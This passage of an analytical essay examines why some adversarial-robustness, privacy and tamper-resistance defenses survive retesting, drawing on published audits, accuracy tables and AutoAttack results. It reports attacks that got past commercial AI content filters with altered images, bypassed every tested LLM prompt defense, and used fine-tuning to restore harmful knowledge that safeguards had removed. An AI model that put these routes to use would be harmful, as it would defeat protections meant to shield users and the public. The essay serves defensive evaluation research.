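The defenses that held and those that broke all had precise threat models, so having one can't explain why some held. Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) kept their attacks within the limits set in each defense's own paper, and only two of the 22 defenses they audited held. Neither audit set out to test defenses without a threat model, so we can't tell from them whether such defenses do even worse.

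Whether a defense survived or broke can only be judged against a stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues argue that a scientific claim must be one that some possible experiment could contradict. If Mądry's group had called its MNIST network "robust" without stating a limit, it would have been unclear whether later attacks that changed a few pixels a lot refuted the claim, because the group could have replied that it never meant such attacks. Since the group set a limit of 0.3 per pixel, anyone can subtract the original image from the altered one and see whether an attack counts.

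Gaps in a threat model cause such disputes. Diffusion purification is hard to judge partly because its threat model didn't limit how often an attacker could resubmit an image. Another defense in the 2018 audit rebuilt each image from patches of clean ones, and its developers told Athalye's group that it might be stronger against an attacker who didn't know exactly how it did this. That may be true, but it is a different claim from the one that failed.

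The usual threat model for images, an l-infinity budget, also makes it practical to train against attacks. A single clipping operation moves an image back inside the budget, so a defender can run the attack millions of times during training. A limit such as "changes that people wouldn't notice" is closer to what users care about, but no simple operation enforces it. Defenders can train against a threat model that is easy to search as well as precise, but precision alone doesn't make a network robust.

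### High clean accuracy as a warning sign

If real robustness requires giving up clean accuracy, defenses that seem to give up little should break more often. The 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein retested at 8/255 are a good test of this, because each has a clean accuracy, a published robustness claim and a result under the same attacks.

| Clean accuracy | Models | Lost up to 5 points | Lost 5 to 10 points | Lost more than 10 points |
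|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 89.9% | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Below 89.9% | 18 | 15 | 1 | 2 |

All seven models in the top row lost more than 15 points, and no survivor had a clean accuracy above 89.7%. If clean accuracy were unrelated to the outcome, the chance that the seven most accurate models would all be among the nine that broke would be about 1 in 13,000. That figure overstates the evidence, because four of the seven come from three papers with overlapping authors. Counting those four as one model raises the chance to about 1 in 500. The 89.9% cutoff was also chosen after seeing the results, which further weakens the evidence.

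Croce and Hein's separate tests of randomized defenses provide a small check on new data. In those tests, three versions of one method had clean accuracies between 91.0% and 92.8% and lost between 13 and 38 points at 8/255.

Low clean accuracy is much less informative, because several defenses that gave up clean accuracy still broke. One of the 25 models had a clean accuracy of 80.89% and lost 11.52 points of robust accuracy. Another had 89.16% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy fell from a claimed 32.32% to 0.28%. The k-WTA network that Croce and Hein tested had 79.28% clean accuracy and lost 33.9 points of robust accuracy. ME-Net, a randomized defense, had 84.9% when combined with adversarial training and lost 26.5 points.

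The threshold is also out of date. Bartoldson's record network from 2024 has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, which in 2020 would have put it among the seven failures, yet it keeps 73.71% under AutoAttack. Reaching both figures took 300 million synthetic images and an enormous amount of computation. So 89.9% was roughly the highest clean accuracy that robust training could reach with the data and computers of 2020. A more lasting rule is to be suspicious of a defense that has much higher clean accuracy than verified defenses with similar resources, unless there is an explanation for the difference.

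### Does the cost do anything?

Losing clean accuracy doesn't by itself make a network robust. If a network with 95% clean accuracy answered at random on a tenth of all images, its clean accuracy would fall to about 87%, the same as that of Mądry's network, but its robust accuracy would rise by only about one point.

A better explanation is that a loss of accuracy is a sign that the defense has changed the network's decisions. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant changes no decisions, so every adversarial example still works. To become robust, a network has to answer differently on attacked images. In principle it could do this without getting more clean images wrong, but training that changes the answers near an image usually changes some answers on clean images too. More data has reduced this side effect.

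On this view, five of the seven accurate models had traded robustness for clean accuracy, which their published figures didn't show. They kept between 27% and 37% accuracy under AutoAttack, far more than an undefended network. Compared with Mądry's network, one had 3.1 points more clean accuracy and 7.6 points less robust accuracy, and another had 5.7 more and 17.1 less. The remaining two of the seven had almost no robust accuracy (0.26% and 0.00%).

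A defense can survive a retest and still be impractical or protect against too little. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used plain PGD on publicly available image models to alter pictures, then gave the pictures to commercial AI models. In hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or get past content filters, they succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and task. They write that adversarial training "remains empirically robust", but that it becomes impractical for large models and doesn't carry over to other threat models. They also write that smoothing certificates typically cover only changes smaller than those a person could miss.

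### Simplicity, open code and modest claims

Simplicity mainly makes a defense easier to test and doesn't by itself make it robust. Adversarial training is simple and held up, but k-WTA, which only replaces one function with another, broke. Complex defenses also broke in the 2020 audit. Tramèr and colleagues found that these defenses often have only one or two parts that matter, and that attacks on those parts were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Randomized smoothing, however, keeps its certificates even when a diffusion model is part of the vote.

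Publishing the code doesn't protect a defense either. Four of the nine defenses in the 2018 audit had complete code available when Athalye's group wrote it up, and three of those four broke. For all thirteen defenses in the 2020 audit, the code was public or available on request. Publishing code mainly affects which defenses get tested. According to Carlini and colleagues, Athalye's group spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as evaluating their security. Several teams didn't reply to Croce and Hein, or had no model or code to give them, so some defenses may look unbroken only because nobody else can run them.

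The 25 models don't clearly show that smaller robustness claims are more likely to hold. The 15 survivors had claimed between 36.3% and 62.5%. The three lowest claims, between 15.5% and 32.3%, fell to less than 0.3%, and the two highest, 66.9% and 68.7%, also failed badly. A low figure from a weak attack is no more reliable than a high one. The low claim for cascade adversarial training held because its developers had obtained it with a strong attack.

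### A search as good as the attacker's

The most robust defenses in Croce and Hein's sample are variations on Mądry's adversarial training or fine-tune networks trained that way. This suggests that defenses last if they optimize directly for the worst case, but thermometer encoding and k-WTA broke even though they were also combined with adversarial training. At least four of the seven accurate models came from variants of adversarial training that replaced the full PGD attack with one that needed less computation or had a different objective. Tramèr and colleagues identified weak training attacks in three of their thirteen defenses, and found that many defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

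The main difference, then, is how close the defender's search comes to the true worst case. Certificates instead prove a minimum accuracy that no attack can reduce. On MNIST, the most robust network in Croce and Hein's tests was trained for certificates, and its 93.96% accuracy under attack was close to the 93.32% minimum its developers had proved.

This explanation risks being circular, because the usual evidence that a defender searched well is that later attackers did little better. One candidate for a sign visible before the retest is the gap between a model's accuracy under an ordinary PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss and its accuracy under all four parts of AutoAttack together. This gap was at most 4.1 points for the 15 survivors and at least 7.9 points for nine of the other ten models. The exception had a gap of only 1.8 points because the ordinary attack alone cut its accuracy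 to 2%, far below the 15.5% claimed.

The gap correctly separates 24 of the 25 models into those that held and those that broke, but it isn't an independent predictor. For six of the nine models that broke, the published figure was within four points of the cross-entropy result. Their developers had probably used a similar attack. If so, the size of the later loss follows almost automatically from the gap. Still, they could have run this comparison before publishing.

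Usable gradients explain why a claim is accurate, not why a network is robust, because undefended networks have excellent gradients and almost no robustness. A claim can also survive when gradients are badly masked. One such network in Croce and Hein's tests had a claimed robust accuracy of only 43.17%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%.

A proof of robustness is enough on its own if it covers every perturbation the threat model allows and the implementation matches the proof. The proof behind k-WTA did not limit what an attack could do. PGD adversarial training has held up since 2017 without any proof of robustness. A sound proof and a good search for adversarial examples during training both seem to work by leaving a stronger attacker little to find within the perturbation budget.

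### Reasons to doubt the pattern

Most of the 15 surviving models use some form of Mądry's training loop, so their success is closer to one repeated result than to 15 separate ones. The survivors rely on about three distinct ideas: training on the worst input changes found, bounding the network's outputs layer by layer, and voting over noisy copies of the input. With so few ideas and so many features to choose from, someone who already knows the outcomes can easily find a feature that matches them.

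Attackers have also put more effort into some defenses than others. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that breaking one defense took about two and a half hours, starting from the first look at the code. It describes this as typical and says the attacks in the 2020 audit took about as long. A defense may therefore remain unbroken only because nobody has spent that long attacking it.

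Survival is stronger evidence of robustness when many people have tried to break the defense. Mądry's networks, the best-known survivor, were the target of public challenges for years, and researchers routinely try new attacks on them, so they have been tested far more than the defenses that were broken in an afternoon. The evidence is weaker for the obscure survivors, some of which may have faced little beyond AutoAttack. Certified defenses rest on proofs, so the number of attacks hardly matters except as a check on the code.

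### The same test on privacy defenses

Evidence from other fields can test explanations that came from image defenses. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024), the attacker tries to find out whether a particular image was in a model's training data. This can be harmful if, for example, the data come from patients with one disease. The attack's score is the share of training images it identifies while mistaking at most 0.1% of other images for training images.

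Earlier evaluations averaged this score over a whole dataset. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, the average was about 4%, but for the most exposed image it was 99.9%. Aerni and colleagues illustrate the problem with an absurd "defense" that announces whether one particular person's record is in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. On a large enough dataset, it passes an averaged test. (The average over 28 attacks hid TAR's weak spots in much the same way.)

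The researchers measured leakage on unusual images they had planted in the training data, such as mislabeled pictures, and adapted the attack when a defense required it. They tested five defenses without a full privacy guarantee, and the measured leakage rose by a factor of two to more than fifty.

For comparison, Aerni and colleagues used DP-SGD, a training method that limits how much any single example can influence each update and then adds noise. With enough noise, DP-SGD provably protects privacy. They wanted accuracy comparable to the other defenses, so they added so little noise that the formal guarantee was practically meaningless. At 91% accuracy, DP-SGD still leaked at least 5.5 times less than the defenses with similar accuracy. A version with at least 88% accuracy leaked ten times less than the most private of the five other defenses and was slightly more accurate.

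This result helps separate the effect of a defense's proof from the effect of its mechanism. DP-SGD did best without a useful proof, apparently because it directly limits the influence of one example, which is what the attacker exploits. SELENA, one of the five losing defenses, had a proof that part of its system reveals nothing about an image to someone who queries it only about that image. But a model trained on a mislabelled image also gives wrong answers for near-duplicates, and SELENA passes those answers on. The attack scored 52.7% on mislabelled images whose duplicate might also be in the data, which is about the most it could achieve because the duplicate was present only half the time.

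DP-SGD also stopped giving reasonable privacy when Aerni and colleagues pushed it to about 92% accuracy. They suspect that a model has to memorize some rare examples to classify similar ones correctly, which would limit how much privacy any defense can give without losing accuracy.

The comparison has weaknesses. It uses one dataset, the researchers tuned the DP-SGD baseline themselves, and nobody knew of a stronger attack designed for DP-SGD in which the attacker sees only the finished model. DP-SGD's good result is therefore partly due to a lack of better attacks, and the same doubt applies to adversarial training.

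Language-model defenses against malicious prompts fit the pattern of the two audits. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed all twelve defenses they tested, most of which had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations.

### Scoring tamper resistance

The same features apply, with some stretching, to the three kinds of safeguard for open-weight models.

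| | Simulated tampering (TAR) | Filtered training data | Raised curvature (SpecDef) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, checkable attack set | steps are countable, but the choice of attack is open | the same | ordinary fine-tuning, with the layers left as released |
| Worst case handled directly | only through short sampled attacks | no | no; it raises curvature, which doesn't bound training time |
| Gradients usable | no, the first steps mislead | apparently yes | no, by design |
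| Claim | 5,000 steps, later hundreds | 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens | slows ordinary fine-tuning, but not a skilled attacker |
| Cost | 11 points of general knowledge, far more on written tasks | pretraining from scratch, up to 2 points of general knowledge | up to 1 point on benchmarks, but harmless fine-tuning fails too |
| After retests | first claim failed | weakened | its developers' own attack undoes it |

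TAR resembles thermometer encoding in that its developers trained against an attack that was a poor guide to the worst one. Related methods have the same weakness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four methods for making models hard to retrain, mainly on image generation and classification. They varied the harmful data, the fine-tuning method and the starting weights, one at a time. Each kind of change substantially weakened the protection, and in many cases the model relearned the harmful skill nearly as well as an unprotected one. Nguyen and colleagues report that models protected by TAR, RepNoise and their own method all end up about equally harmful under the strongest attacks, and they suspect that current defenses share a limit.

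SpecDef is closer to multiplying a classifier's scores by a constant, because it leaves the model's answers unchanged and only makes gradient steps unreliable. Its small effect on benchmark scores would be a warning sign if Rosati and colleagues had claimed security against skilled attackers, but they did not, and they published the attack that defeats it. They also cite the 2018 audit as a reason not to rely on noisy gradients. Their narrower claim, that SpecDef slows people who fine-tune the model with ordinary methods, remains plausible as long as the curvature is high enough.

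Filtering changes what the model learns instead of hiding what it has learned, which may be why it has held up better than TAR. When Rosati's group varied the step size, the strongly filtered model reached only 47.6% on the biology questions after 510 steps at a step size of 10⁻⁵. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, it passed 60% after about 126 steps, compared with 66 for TAR and 10 for an unprotected Llama model. The comparison is rough because the filtered model is a different model with a different starting point. It had also scored 40.8% before the attack, which suggests that the test still included easily guessed questions.

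Even so, tripling the step size turned a failed attack into a successful one. Filtering has no search method like PGD and no certified bound, so nobody knows how close any of these attacks comes to the fastest way of teaching the model what was filtered out. A limit on steps or computing power is easy to check afterwards, but it leaves the attacker free to choose the data, the optimizer and the form of the weights. No operation like clipping reduces those choices to a set that a defender can search thoroughly during training.
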